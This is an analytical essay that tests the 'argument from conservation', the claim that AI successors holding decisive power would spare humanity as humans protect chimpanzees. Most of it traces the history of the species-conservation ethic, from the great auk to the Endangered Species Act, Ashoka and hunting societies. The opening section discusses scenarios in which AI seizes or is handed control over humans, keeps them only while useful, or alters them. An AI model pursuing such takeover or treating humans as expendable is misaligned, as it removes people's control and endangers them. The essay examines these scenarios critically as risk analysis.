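# Is the Human Conservation Ethic a Contingent Trait That AI Successors Might Lack?

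## The argument from conservation and how to test it

The argument from conservation uses an analogy to infer how very powerful AI systems would treat people. Humans could drive most large animals extinct if they tried, and they have wiped out many species unintentionally. They also pay for nature reserves, ban hunting and leave land unfarmed to help certain species survive. Some people infer that AI systems with a comparable advantage over humans would do something similar for humanity. Others think this habit is peculiar to humans and see no particular reason for a machine to share it.

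The *conservation ethic* is the view that letting a species die out is wrong or regrettable in itself, and that preventing it is worth some sacrifice. Someone who gives money to save a frog they will never see holds this ethic. A fishing fleet that limits its catch so that there will be cod next year is only managing a stock, and its owners might not mind if a more profitable fish replaced the cod. *AI successors* are AI systems, not necessarily hostile or conscious, that come to hold the decisive power humans hold now, whether they seize it or people gradually hand it over.

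### The premises, and the one that is missing

The argument runs like this:

1. Humans hold decisive power over other species.
2. Humans nevertheless protect some of those species, at a cost to themselves.
3. AI successors would stand to humans as humans stand to other species.
4. So AI successors would probably protect humans, at a cost to themselves.

Its best-known advocate is Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the Grok chatbot. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026, Musk said that an AI with xAI's mission, understanding the universe, would care about carrying humanity into the future. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, objected that humans are also trying to understand the universe but are not expanding the range of chimpanzees. Musk replied that people have made protected zones for them: "Even though humans could exterminate all chimpanzees, we've chosen not to do so." Bateman (2023) reported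 in UnHerd that Musk had drawn the same parallel in an interview with Tucker Carlson and argued that an AI trained to value understanding the universe would be less likely to threaten people.

Musk holds the premise about power in a strong form. He told Patel that human intelligence will at some point be less than 1% of all intelligence if current trends continue, and that he does not expect humans to control something vastly more intelligent than they are. In *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), an interview with *The Economist* that July, he used chimpanzees again, this time to explain why humans will probably not be in control in ten years: it is hard to imagine chimpanzees in charge of a much cleverer species. So the same animal serves in one interview as a reason to expect humans to lose control, and in the other as a reason to think they might survive losing it. (Musk does not offer this as a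 guarantee. "These things are only probabilities," he told Patel.)

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reject the argument. In *Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, a page of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they call the human preference for ecological preservation "another weird contingent drive". They expect AI systems to end up with strange and complicated desires of their own, and think even a humanlike urge to preserve the natural world probably would not turn out very well for people.

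As it stands, the argument is not valid. The premises about power explain why humans are *able* to spare the chimpanzee, but the conclusion is about what AI successors would *choose*. A parody of the same form shows the gap: humans hold decisive power over cattle, and humans eat cattle; AI successors would stand to humans as humans stand to cattle; so AI successors would probably eat humans. Nobody finds this persuasive, because people eat cattle to satisfy hunger and an evolved taste for meat, and AI successors would have neither. The original argument needs the premise that whatever produces the protective motive in humans will also be present in AI successors. The matching premise about the motive for eating cattle is plainly false. With its own premise added, the original argument is respectable, and nearly all of the disagreement between Musk and his critics is about whether that premise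 is true.

The premise about power also omits a difference between the two cases. Chimpanzees did not shape human motives, whereas people train AI systems and can at least try to choose what those systems care about. Musk relies on this difference when he speaks of "AI with the right values", and he said that he would emphasize the expansion of human consciousness to Grok. His version of the argument is therefore partly a plan, and the chimpanzee example is meant to show that what the plan requires has happened before.

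### Contingent, convergent, and how much a precedent predicts

A *contingent trait* is one that depends on accidents of human biology or history, so that other capable minds would often lack it. In *Human Values Are Contingent*, another page of their supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of people wincing when they see someone else drop a rock on their toe. They guess that this began with ancestral primates who needed to predict one another, though they say the real story is probably more complicated. Because these primates had similar brains, each could use its own to simulate what a neighbour was thinking. On this account, people wince because the simulation affects their own feelings. An AI does not start with a humanlike brain that it can use in this way and has to learn its model of people from scratch, so it could know that the toe hurts without feeling anything itself.

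A *convergent trait* is one that capable minds would tend to develop despite different origins. Seeking useful information is among the safest examples, since more knowledge of the world helps with nearly any goal. In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish this behavior from the human feeling that drives it, and argue that many minds would seek information but few would delight in it. People investigate odd things partly because they enjoy it. A different sort of mind could do the same investigating by estimating how useful each piece of information would be, without any enjoyment.

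That distinction affects Musk's argument for expecting protection. He thinks an AI trying to understand the universe would rather see how humanity develops than look at "a bunch of rocks". If that interest is something like human fascination, the argument depends on AI successors having a trait that may well be contingent. If the AI only calculates that people are a source of useful information, it has a reason to keep them around while they can still teach it something, and it is unclear how long that would be.

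AI could have a trait even if that trait is contingent in humans. English is contingent, since presumably nobody would speak it if history were rerun from the Bronze Age, yet language models write it fluently because they learned from the writing of people who spoke it. AI successors could acquire the conservation ethic in the same way, or developers could instill it deliberately, so the missing premise could be true even if the ethic is purely an accident of human history. Contingency would rule out only the version of the argument in which any sufficiently intelligent system arrives at the ethic without anyone needing to instill it.

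*Predictive force* is how much a precedent should change one's estimate of what will happen in a new case. It depends on what we already know about how much such cases vary. We can predict a piece of pure copper's melting point almost exactly after melting one other piece, because we know that pieces of pure copper vary little, but meeting one islander who plays the cello gives us very little information about the next islander, because we know that people vary much more. The human treatment of other species is also a single observation, of what one dominant intelligent species has done with its power. Its predictive force depends on how much powerful minds vary in what they care about.

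### Three claims that people run together

Even if AI successors have some protective motive, they may not act on it, and people may not be glad if they do.

Humans often have a motive without acting on it. Many people regret the loss of a species and still vote for the dam that causes it. Yudkowsky and Soares note that humans often give up preservation when they have to choose between it and some other goal, though they allow that better technology might remove many of those choices. Musk thinks the motive would win because an AI would gain so little by acting against it. He told Patel that eliminating humanity would give an AI only a minuscule increase in the number of robots or solar cells, and would lose it all the information that humanity embodies. An AI that places a value *v* on keeping humans, and could get a value *c* from the best alternative use of the resources they take up,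 keeps them if *v* > *c*. Musk's point is that *c* is tiny, so even a faint interest in people would be enough.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* (2026), thinks that Musk makes too easy a comparison when he says that humans are more interesting than rocks. An AI seeking interesting things would compare humans with everything else it could make from the same matter and energy, including many kinds of other AIs. In that case *c* need not be small. This objection works well against an AI that is trying to maximize interest, but less well against one that cares about humans in particular, because it would accept no substitute. That kind of care is closer to how conservationists feel about chimpanzees.

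Musk himself once drew a much gloomier lesson from the same apes about how people would fare. Axios' *Elon Musk: Humans must merge with machines* reports a 2018 interview in which he said that *Homo sapiens*, once it became much smarter than other primates, pushed them into very small habitats. He mentioned zoos, and jungles so narrowly bounded that they were "sort of like big cages", and called this "one possible outcome for us". His 2018 and 2026 remarks are compatible, because the same patch of forest can be both a protected zone for chimpanzees and a small corner of the world with chimpanzees in it. The comparison with apes alone is therefore not enough to determine whether people should be reassured.

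Humans could also survive but be altered. Mowshowitz doubts that people would have a good time if an AI optimized humanity to be as interesting as possible to AI. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine AIs that preserve a version of humans with music or loneliness edited out. One difficulty is that the weaker party cannot easily list in advance what it would want to rule out. Conitzer asks how ants, had they been in a position to align humans with ants' interests, could have done so, given that humans have options no ant could have imagined.

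Each claim depends on the one before, so their probabilities multiply. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 60% chance that AI successors have the motive, a 60% chance that it is strong enough if they have it, and a 60% chance that humans fare well if they act on it. The chance that people do well by this route is then 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216, or about 22%, even though each step is more likely than not. The other 78% is not the probability of disaster, because AI successors might treat people well for other reasons, or might never exist. If the argument from conservation fails, we lose one reason for optimism, but we would need further argument to justify pessimism.

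### The order of the checks

The missing premise is about what causes the human motive for conservation. Nobody can judge whether an AI would have that cause without a rough idea of what it is, so it makes sense to examine the human case first.

1. When did the ethic arise? If people held decisive power over other species for a long time before many of them minded using it, then power and intelligence do not produce the ethic by themselves, and something further has to explain it. If the ethic is about as old as the power, the case for convergence improves.

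2. Did other societies reach it independently? If only one tradition did, the ethic looks like an accident of that tradition's history. Several independent arrivals would make that explanation a poor one, but they would leave human biology as a possible cause, since all of those societies share it. A bad result here would therefore hurt the argument more than a good result would help.

3. What motives does the ethic consist of? Candidates include an inborn attraction to living things, a sense of beauty, guilt about damage already done, and the worth people place on a species simply existing. The more of the ethic that comes from evolved human feeling, the more the argument depends on AI systems somehow acquiring those feelings. Keeping a species in case it proves useful later is a motive that almost any planner could share. It lapses once the planner is sure that the species is useless, however,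 and it falls outside the ethic as defined above.

4. Does reason alone support it? If there is a sound argument that any rational agent should preserve species, and if rational agents act on sound arguments, the missing premise comes almost free and the history matters much less. The opposing view is the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. If that is right, an AI could follow every step of a conservationist's reasoning and remain unmoved.

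5. How much can one example show? Even a well-understood precedent is still one precedent. The answer depends on how widely one thinks the motives of powerful minds could vary, and someone who thinks that they could vary enormously should move only a little on learning what humans did.

6. What do current AI models show? Here the evidence comes from AI itself, and it could partly outweigh a poor result on the human side. If models pick up the ethic from human writing and act on it when doing so costs them something they are otherwise pursuing, that supports the missing premise, however accidental the ethic was in humans. Models that merely talk like conservationists support it much less. Either way there is a further step from today's models to systems that hold decisive power.

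7. What would the motive protect? This check is worth making only if the motive has some real chance of being there, and it bears on whether the motive would be strong enough and whether people would fare well under it. Human conservation is selective, and it usually aims to keep a species going, which is compatible with a very small population. A reserve with a few thousand people in it would be enough to make the conclusion of the argument true.

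## When saving species became a moral aim in Europe and America

Until about 1800, most educated Europeans could not have held the conservation ethic because they did not believe a species could die out. Carl Linnaeus, the Swedish naturalist who founded the modern system of naming species, wrote in 1737, "We will never believe that a species could totally vanish from the earth." In *How an Icelandic Bird Led to the Discovery of Human-Caused Extinction*, Pálsson connects this view with the belief in a perfect Creation, in which God had made every living kind at once and none could be added or lost.

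People knew that hunters could wipe out an animal in a district. *Wild Bird Protection and Nesting Boxes* quotes the English jurist William Blackstone, who defended the old game laws partly because he thought game would be "extirpated by a general liberty" to hunt. In Poland the king's gamekeepers guarded the last herd of aurochs, the wild ancestor of cattle, until the last cow died in 1627. But the owners protected these animals so that they could keep hunting them.

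In 1796 the French anatomist Georges Cuvier gave strong evidence that some species had disappeared. He compared the teeth and jaws of living elephants with those of fossil mammoths, and found that African and Indian elephants were separate species and that the mammoth belonged to neither. An animal that large could hardly be living somewhere unnoticed, so Cuvier concluded that it was extinct, and he later argued the same for other large fossil mammals. He attributed the extinctions to natural catastrophes in the distant past, so they gave people no reason to feel responsible.

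The British geologist Charles Lyell discussed how people exterminate other species in the second volume of his *Principles of Geology* (1832), but it did not trouble him much. He thought that we have "no reason to repine at the havoc committed", since every species that spreads over a wide area displaces others.

### Newton and Wolley in Iceland

The great auk was a flightless seabird of the North Atlantic that weighed around five kilograms. It was hard to catch in the water but nearly helpless on land, where it had to breed. Pálsson, who wrote a book about the bird, told McNamara in *'It was clearly a human assault on the species'* that European sailors killed great auks by the thousand at Newfoundland in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, to eat on the voyage home. By the nineteenth century only small colonies remained, and museums were competing for skins and eggs. As the birds became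 scarcer, prices rose, which gave fishermen more reason to hunt the rest.

Two English egg collectors, John Wolley and Alfred Newton, sailed to Iceland in April 1858 to find out whether the great auk still existed. Wolley had given up a medical career to build one of the largest egg collections in the world, and the two men wanted the auk's eggs as well as specimens of the bird. They sent an Icelander to search a more distant rock under a contract described in the New York Review of Books review of Pálsson's book. If he found only one bird, the contract required him to collect it and preserve it whole as a specimen. If he found more, he was to take no more than half. Pálsson reads this as an attempt to balance collecting against protection. The reviewer thinks Pálsson may make too much of it, because Wolley and Newton knew at that point only that the bird had become scarce.

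The two men spent most of the time from 21 May to 14 July in the fishing village of Kirkjuvogur, waiting for a sea calm enough to let them land on Eldey, the rock where the great auk had last bred. They never got to land, but they interviewed everyone they could find who had seen or hunted the bird, and Wolley filled some 900 pages of notebooks. He died the following year, aged 36, leaving Newton to publish the results. *Abstract of Mr. J. Wolley's Researches in Iceland respecting the Gare-fowl* (1861) draws on old documents and nearly a hundred living witnesses ("gare-fowl" is an old name for the great auk).

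Newton's account was mostly a list of killings. In 1808 the crew of a privateer under British colors spent a whole day on the Geirfuglasker, then the main breeding rock in the area, killing birds and trampling eggs and young. In 1813, when war had brought the Faroe Islands close to starvation, their governor sent a ship to Iceland for supplies. The crew landed on one of the rocks, killed all the birds they could and reached Reykjavik with 24 great auks on board, besides others they had already salted. The Geirfuglasker sank during a volcanic eruption in 1830, and that year fishermen discovered a colony on Eldey. They took about twenty birds from it that season and 24 the next. The fishermen sold them to merchants, who supplied dealers and museums abroad. Newton guessed that hunters had taken about sixty birds from Eldey by 1844, and thought most of the skins and eggs then in collections had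 come from there.

The last successful trip set out one evening between 2 and 5 June 1844, at the request of a merchant. Three men climbed onto the rock, where they saw two great auks among the other seabirds and caught both. One man picked up an egg, found it broken, and put it down again. The crew strangled the birds, and their leader, Vilhjálmur Hákonarson, sold them for about £9. Fourteen years later Hákonarson hosted Wolley and Newton in Kirkjuvogur, and they talked to all twelve of the crew who were still alive.

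Newton concluded that people had destroyed the species, or very nearly. He disagreed with Richard Owen, the leading British anatomist of the day. Newton replied that even if the bird needed very particular breeding places, only one was known to have disappeared, and people had hunted the bird at all the others from the earliest times. Later evidence supports Newton. Pálsson cites a 2019 study by Jessica Thomas and colleagues, who sequenced DNA from great auks across the bird's former range. They found a lot of genetic diversity and no sign that environmental change had played a crucial part, and concluded that hunting alone was enough to explain the extinction.

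According to The New York Review of Books, the hunters spoke of their trips openly and without shame. Pálsson told McNamara that he found no mention of extinction in the notebooks. The Icelanders assumed that the rest of the birds were nesting in Greenland or the Faroes.

Newton's own first response, in 1861, also fell short of the conservation ethic. He thought that if anyone rediscovered the great auk, its extinction would soon follow, and he asked his readers to make the best use of the opportunity. He wanted the last bird to go to London Zoo, where a good artist could draw it alive and Owen could dissect it after it died. He wrote that "our science demands something else" than a few more skins and eggs. He mourned the knowledge that would be lost with the bird, but he did not propose to save it.

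### Counting birds as an actuary would

Over the next few years Newton came to see extinction as a slow process that people could interrupt. Cowles (2012), in *A Victorian extinction*, argues that this view made him important. Newton studied what he called "the exterminating process" scientifically, and he made it the focus of animal protection in place of cruelty. Britain's existing anti-cruelty societies were concerned with how much an animal suffered, while Newton wanted to know how its death affected the species.

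Newton illustrated the difference in a letter to Charles Darwin in March 1874. He asked how an actuary would compare a bird's worth in late summer with its worth in early spring if its life counted only "as an instrument in preserving the species". Suppose, to take invented figures, that each pair of birds raises four young by August, and that on average two of those six birds live to breed the following March. A bird alive in August then has a one in three chance of breeding, so shooting a bird in March removes three times as many breeders, on average, as shooting one in August. The bird suffers equally in either month. Newton compared the matter to a poultry yard, presumably because a farmer can eat surplus chickens in the autumn but would be foolish to kill the hens just before they lay.

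This reasoning leads to a *close time*, a part of the year when killing is illegal, and allows shooting during the rest. Someone concerned only with cruelty would find it strange to ban killing for only part of the year.

Newton made his case in public in August 1868, at the Norwich meeting of the British Association for the Advancement of Science. Heaton (2018) reconstructs the speech from the local press. Newton attacked gamekeepers for killing birds of prey and "Cockney sportsmen" for shooting seabirds in the breeding season. He wanted the law to treat shooting a hawk or a seagull out of season like shooting a pheasant. He also said that a lady who wore kittiwake feathers in her hat bore the mark of a murderess, and complained that no birds were "so cruelly persecuted" as seafowl. He was thus willing to appeal to feelings about cruelty to persuade a crowd, although he carefully separated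 those feelings from his own argument in a letter.

Others were also working on the problem, some of them before him. Around 1857 two women had written to the magazine *Punch* to lament the shooting of seabirds at Flamborough Head in Yorkshire, and one of them proposed a ban, according to SciPer's *Land Brutes and Sea Birds*. *Punch* agreed that the shooting was cruel but distinguished the gull-shooters, whom it called snobs, from gentlemen who shot game. *Pioneers of Conservation* (Clarke, 2004) describes how Francis Orpen Morris, a clergyman and popular naturalist who opposed Darwin, worked to organize a bird protection society nearby, and says that the movement drew on humanitarian as well as scientific concerns. In 1868 the vicar of Bridlington, Henry Barnes-Lawrence, called the meeting that founded the Association for the Protection of Sea-Birds. Its supporters included landowners, several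 members of Parliament and the Archbishop of York, according to Hull History Centre's *The Association for the Protection of Sea-Birds* records.

### The Act of 1869

One of those members, Christopher Sykes, brought a bill to the House of Commons in February 1869. He said his grounds were "no mere sentimental or humanitarian grounds, though these were strong enough". According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, he appealed to three groups of constituents. Farmers up to twenty miles inland had relied on seabirds to follow the plow and eat grubs. Merchant sailors who heard the birds' cries in fog knew they were close to rocks. Sykes had a paper showing that more ships had run aground at Flamborough Head as the birds declined. Deep-sea fishermen watched for birds hovering over the shoals. He mentioned the visitors who might one day find the cliffs "a silent wilderness" only at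 the end.

At the second reading in March, Sykes said he knew nothing about the natural history side of the question. Another member, Owen Stanley, supported the bill as a way to stop "wanton cruelty" and prevent shipwrecks. In April a Scottish opponent, William Fordyce, called it an extension of the Game Laws and said that nobody had shown any decline in Scotland, but the House voted down his attempt to exclude Scotland from the bill. No speaker in these three debates argued that it would be wrong in itself for a species to die out.

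The Sea Birds Preservation Act, which became law that June, made it an offense to kill about thirty named kinds of seabird between 1 April and 1 August. It did not protect their eggs, and men kept climbing down the Yorkshire cliffs to gather them. Morris complained for years that Parliament had set the wrong dates.

These speeches are not a reliable guide to the campaign's motives. Sykes was trying to get a bill through a house full of landowners. He thought sentimental grounds "strong enough" but preferred to talk about shipwrecks, probably because that argument would win votes. The campaigners included people who loved birds, people who hated cruelty and at least one professor who was worried about species. But the debates do show that in 1869 nobody expected the extinction of a species, in itself, to persuade Parliament.

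Later in the century, people made the moral argument more openly. In 1887 Newton told the British Association that New Zealand's native birds were vanishing. *Extracts from Professor Newton's Address to the Biological Section* quotes a report that one could live there for months without seeing one. Their disappearance would have harmed few British farmers or sailors. Hardwicke Rawnsley, a clergyman and co-founder of the National Trust, attacked the trade in feathers for hats in *Ad Misericordiam*. He objected to its cruelty and its "unkindness to far generations", and said that God had sent each of these birds into the world with a message. But when he discussed legislation in *The Wild Birds Protection Amendment Act*, he cited both the pleasure of a country walk and the value to farmers of owls and kestrels that eat voles.

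### From useful birds to endangered species

Americans were slower to respond, although they were watching much larger losses. In 1857 an Ohio Senate committee refused to protect the passenger pigeon, which flew in flocks of hundreds of millions, because the committee thought such a prolific species needed no protection. Market hunters had nearly wiped out the bird in the wild by 1900, and the last one died in Cincinnati Zoo on 1 September 1914.

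Some officials foresaw the loss of the bison and welcomed it. Columbus Delano, the Secretary of the Interior, wrote in 1873 that he would not seriously regret its total disappearance from the prairies, because the Plains Indians depended on it and would then have to settle on reservations. Congress passed a bill the next year to restrict the killing, but President Grant let it lapse unsigned. In 1886 William Hornaday, the chief taxidermist of the US National Museum, went to Montana to shoot bison for display before they were gone. Like Newton, he began as a collector and became a campaigner. Congress gave the few bison in Yellowstone effective protection in 1894, and in 1905 Hornaday helped found the American Bison Society, which appealed to national pride as well as to regret.

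The Lacey Act of 1900 made it a federal offense to carry game across state lines if it was killed in breach of state law. It also authorized the government to restore game birds where they had become scarce, and restricted imports of animals that might harm crops. The argument for the Act was still mainly that wildlife was useful. The Act's sponsor, the Iowa congressman John Lacey, mentioned the lost pigeons but relied heavily on the value to farmers of birds that ate insects.

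That same month, in May 1900, the European colonial powers signed a convention in London in which they agreed to protect some African animals for a different reason, that they might die out. The convention listed species that nobody was to kill. It included vultures, owls and a few other birds "on account of their usefulness", and animals such as the giraffe, the gorilla and the chimpanzee "on account of their rarity and threatened extermination". It also called for reducing the numbers of lions, leopards and other animals that the signatories considered harmful. The convention never came into force because too few signatories ratified it. As late as 1916 the United States and Britain, acting for Canada, agreed to protect only those migratory birds that were "either useful to man or are harmless".

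The decisive change came in 1973. In March, delegates in Washington concluded CITES, the treaty on international trade in endangered species, which bans commercial trade in species threatened with extinction and regulates trade in others that could become so. In December President Nixon signed the Endangered Species Act, after the House had approved the final text by 355 votes to 4. The Act forbids federal agencies to take actions likely to wipe out a listed species, and it covers plants and obscure animals that nobody hunts, eats or trades. Five years later the Supreme Court applied it to stop a nearly finished dam in Tennessee for the sake of the snail darter, a small fish that most people had never heard of. (Congress then exempted the dam.)

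Even so, the reasons given in 1973 were still mostly about people. Congress declared that species have "esthetic, ecological, educational, historical, recreational, and scientific value to the Nation", and it excluded insect pests that pose an overwhelming risk to humans. The CITES preamble refers to protecting wild animals and plants for this generation and those to come, and to their economic value. The phrase "intrinsic value" appears in the European wildlife convention signed at Bern in 1979, and then in the first line of the Convention on Biological Diversity of 1992. So 1973 is a reasonable date for when binding law began to protect species whether or not anyone had a use for them, but lawmakers did not give the loss of a species in itself as the reason until a few years later.

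### Was the ethic waiting to happen?

Humans had the power to exterminate other species long before saving them became a moral aim. Polynesian settlers in New Zealand wiped out the moa, a family of giant flightless birds, by about the fifteenth century, and Russian hunters destroyed Steller's sea cow within thirty years of its discovery in 1741. In the European tradition, centuries passed between gaining this power and objecting to its use, so the ethic cannot simply be a product of power and intelligence.

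A defender of convergence can reply that people needed more than power. They also had to know that a species can go extinct, and they had to be wealthy enough to give something up to save one. On this reading, the ethic came late because that knowledge and wealth came late, and it followed fairly quickly once people had both.

The great auk is the best evidence for this reading. The Icelandic hunters could hardly regret ending a species when they believed that the rest of the birds were in Greenland, and the Faroese crew of 1813 had hungry people to feed. Linnaeus would have thought it confused to worry about extinction. The timing also fits reasonably well, since Newton published his evidence in 1861, made his speech in 1868 and saw an Act passed the following year. If Newton had not done this work, others might well have taken his place. The Danish zoologist Japetus Steenstrup had already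 published on the great auk's decline, and *Der Geiervogel und seine Geschichtsschreiber*, a German translation of Newton's 1865 essay on the bird, lists a work on the dying out of animal species by Karl Ernst von Baer, a naturalist in St Petersburg.

On the other reading, the ethic depended on particular people, the habits of collectors and Victorian sentiment. Newton went to Iceland because he belonged to a small circle of men who prized rare eggs. He became an expert on the killing of the last great auks because bad weather left him with nothing to do but interview the hunters. His campaign succeeded alongside a movement against cruelty that had other aims, and it drew on class feeling about who should be allowed to shoot, a quarrel over ladies' hats and a Christian belief that each species was the work of God. That belief had once kept people from conceiving of extinction, but Rawnsley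 drew on it to present extinction as a kind of desecration. A society without these influences might have learned the same facts and done little about them.

Some people learned the facts and remained unmoved. Lyell knew in 1832 that humans exterminate species, and he lived in the richest country in the world. Delano knew that the bison might vanish and thought this would be convenient. Cowles notes that the historian Mark Barrow uses Newton's efforts mainly as a contrast to the lack of an early response in the United States, which had knowledge, power and money. Wealth paid for bird protection societies, but it also paid for the museum collections, the feathered hats and the shooting parties at Flamborough Head. Collectors' money also led to the killing of the last great auks on Eldey.

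The need for preconditions therefore explains fairly well why the ethic did not arise earlier, but much less well why it arose at all. Knowledge, power and wealth allow people who already care about a species to act on that concern, but they do not make anyone care. This matters for the argument from conservation because AI successors would presumably have all three from the start. If these were enough to produce the ethic, the missing premise would look fairly safe. Lyell and Delano suggest that they are not enough even in humans, who share Newton's biology.

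It remains uncertain whether the additional ingredient was peculiar to Victorian Britain or is common among people generally. Evidence from Europe and America cannot settle this, because reformers there were in constant contact with one another. The British Association's committee on a close time drew on laws from Newfoundland, the Isle of Man, France, Germany and the United States, so these countries are closer to one case than to six. Societies that began protecting animals without such contact, as rulers in ancient India and many small communities did, would provide better evidence, provided they were trying to save the species.

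## Whether other societies reached the same aim independently

Farming began independently in the Middle East, China, Mexico and several other places. The alphabet seems to have begun only once, about four thousand years ago, and nearly every alphabet now in use descends from it. If history were rerun, farming would very probably appear again, but the alphabet might not. Checking whether the conservation ethic also arose independently in several societies can help show whether it is convergent or an accident of one tradition.

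In the 1880s the statistician Francis Galton pointed out that many societies may share a custom because they all got it from one source, in which case a hundred examples provide little more evidence of independent origins than one. Societies that never developed the custom also matter. A custom with only a 2% chance of arising in any one society will still arise in about two of every hundred, and someone who looks only at the societies that have it could mistake it for a general human tendency.

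### What would count as an independent origin

A society reached the conservation ethic independently only if it began protecting a species before learning the idea from another society, gave something up to do so, and acted because the species would otherwise disappear. The motive is usually the hardest of these to establish. A ban on killing deer benefits the deer equally whether it was meant to preserve the king's hunting, keep people's diet pure or protect the hunter's soul.

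Smith and Wishnie (2000), in *Conservation and Subsistence in Small-Scale Societies*, reviewed anthropologists' fieldwork using a similar definition. They count a practice as conservation only if it both prevents or reduces the depletion of a resource, the loss of a species or damage to a habitat, and is designed to do so. Hunters who spend every Sunday in church kill fewer animals, but this doesn't count as conservation because they don't go to church for that purpose.

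The test for the ethic is looser than Smith and Wishnie's in one way, because people who tried to save a species and failed would still have held it. It is also stricter, because it excludes people who protect salmon only so that they can keep eating it, whom Smith and Wishnie would count but who are managing a stock.

### Ashoka's protected animals

The most famous early candidate is Ashoka, who ruled most of the Indian subcontinent from about 268 to 232 BC. In his Fifth Pillar Edict, issued 26 years after his coronation, he declared a long list of animals protected. According to the translation in *The Ashokan Edicts Inscribed on the Lauriya Nandangarh Pillar*, the list includes parrots, wild ducks, bats, queen ants, tortoises, porcupines, squirrels, deer and wild asses, and ends with all four-footed creatures that are "neither useful nor edible".

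Ashoka's protection of animals looks very much like the conservation ethic, because it covered some animals that he expressly called useless. The colonial powers of 1900, by contrast, protected vultures because they were useful.

Ashoka's other rules make that reading less likely. He banned killing goats, sheep and pigs that were pregnant or nursing, and their young under six months old. Newton would have approved of sparing breeding females, but these were farm animals in no danger of dying out. Ashoka also forbade castrating cocks, burning husks with living creatures inside, and feeding one animal to another. He banned the sale of fish on certain days, but he chose those days by the phases of the moon and the religious calendar. A close time meant to maintain fish numbers would cover the spawning season.

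The edict gives no reason for the list and does not mention rarity. Singh, in *Inscriptions of Ashoka*, traces the list to Ashoka's commitment to nonviolence toward all living beings, which also led him to reduce the killing of animals for the royal kitchen and to provide medical treatment for animals. She notes that other scholars suggest practical motives, such as limiting forest clearance or controlling forest peoples who blocked the state's access to timber. She also notes that officials would have found the rules extremely hard to enforce.

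In *History of Vegetarianism in India* (2010 edition, edited by Willem Bollée), the Indologist Ludwig Alsdorf traced the list to the lists of inedible animals in the Hindu law-books. The phrase about creatures that people neither use nor eat fits this well, since it assumes that people will go on eating the others. The *Arthashastra*, an ancient manual of statecraft, exactly parallels some of the rules about days without slaughter. Alsdorf concluded that the edict shows Ashoka as "only a normal Hindu sovereign" and has nothing to do with his Buddhism, though he accepted that Ashoka later reinterpreted the rules in the light of nonviolence.

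On either account, Ashoka was not trying to save species. If Singh is right, he cared about each animal's life, much as Britain's anti-cruelty societies cared about its suffering. That is still significant as an independent origin of kindness to animals, because a ruler extended moral concern to them, at some sacrifice, more than two thousand years before the Victorians.

### Groves, taboos and the souls of animals

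In many parts of the world people leave a patch of forest uncut because it is sacred, and rare plants and animals often survive there. Smith and Wishnie discuss Harold Olofson's study of such groves in the Philippines. Olofson found that people protected the groves to keep themselves and their children safe from spirits that cause disease. They did not try to match the protection to the state of the forest as a whole. Olofson called this "incidental conservation".

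Hunting taboos raise the same problem. Luzar, Silvius and Fragoso (2012), in *Church Taboos and Cultural Change in Indigenous Amazonia*, note that Amazonian peoples often regard taboos on game meat as essential to good health, especially for children, menstruating women and the parents of newborns. Scholars disagree about whether such taboos also prevent overhunting. But even if they do, a mother who refuses tapir meat for her baby's sake is not trying to conserve tapirs.

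Smith and Wishnie allow that a taboo might spread because the communities that observe it keep their game and prosper, even though everyone in them explains it by spirits. They would accept this as a kind of design, but they think it would be rare, because neighbors who ignored the taboo would often share the benefit. Even where it happened, the taboo would not be an example of the conservation ethic, because it would work without anyone wanting the species to survive. AI successors would have no reason to inherit such a habit.

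Respect for animals could encourage people to kill more of them. According to the historical studies that Smith and Wishnie cite, hunters among the northern Algonquian peoples of Canada once believed game was inexhaustible and that the souls of animals returned in new bodies if people treated the remains properly. They therefore thought they could keep animals plentiful by killing many and eating them respectfully. Some hunters thought it was an insult to refuse an animal that offered itself. On this evidence, explicit ideas about conservation appeared only after Europeans arrived.

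Like Linnaeus, these hunters thought no species could be lost, so their not developing a conservation ethic is weak evidence about what they would have felt if they had believed species could go extinct.

### When restraint pays

Smith and Wishnie also note that restraint usually means accepting less now in exchange for more later. They therefore expect it most when the resource renews itself quickly, stays in one place and belongs to a small, stable group that can keep outsiders away and punish cheats. They expect it least when traders will buy any amount, when the population is growing fast, or when people can move elsewhere or switch to another resource.

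Slow-breeding animals do badly under this reasoning. Suppose a whale population grows by 3% a year and money earns 7%. Whales worth $100 today would be worth about $134 after ten years if left alone (100 × 1.03¹⁰), while the proceeds of killing them now would grow to about $197 (100 × 1.07¹⁰). An owner who wants only money should kill them all, even if no one else can hunt them. People without banks face a similar choice, since they may die or lose the hunting ground before they benefit from restraint.

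The fieldwork largely agrees with these predictions. Smith and Wishnie cite a survey of 122 societies that found reports of people holding back from a harvest in only 5%, or about six. Most of the convincing cases that they themselves found involve plants or habitats. One of the better cases involving animals comes from the Gitksan and Wet'suwet'en of British Columbia, whose chiefs controlled mountain goat hunting. The goats breed slowly and live in small areas, and people had no good substitute for their wool. A local myth tells of hunters who slaughtered the goats wantonly and the revenge the goats took.

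Sustainable use is much more common than deliberate conservation, mainly because many small societies could not do much damage. Each year, the !Kung of southern Africa killed less than 1% by weight of the large herbivores around them. They could have taken 10–20% a year indefinitely, so they had no need to limit their hunting.

On the Polynesian island of Tikopia, people kept their demands on the island within limits for centuries, by means that included celibacy, infanticide and forced emigration. But the early settlers had already cleared much of the forest and wiped out at least six kinds of bird there, so their descendants were sustaining an orchard rather than the original forest.

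Even so, Smith and Wishnie say that communities have apparently invented rules for managing shared pastures, forests and fisheries independently many times. Managing a stock so that it lasts is thus a good candidate for a convergent trait. But they suggest that saving a species for its own sake makes sense mainly to "urbanized elites in industrial society".

### Hunters in a depleted forest

The anthropologist Michael Alvard tested directly for restraint among the Piro, who live by farming, hunting and fishing in the Peruvian Amazon. He spent 16 months with them between 1988 and 1991, followed 79 hunts, and interviewed hunters about 124 more.

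Alvard's *Conservation by native peoples* (1994) compares two predictions. Hunters who want as much meat as possible for their time should go where game is plentiful, but should also shoot any worthwhile animal they meet where game is scarce. Hunters who are conserving should leave the animals in scarce areas alone so that their numbers can recover. The forest around the Piro village was already short of game. The hunters spent more time in richer areas, as both theories predict, but pursued prey when they came across it in depleted ones.

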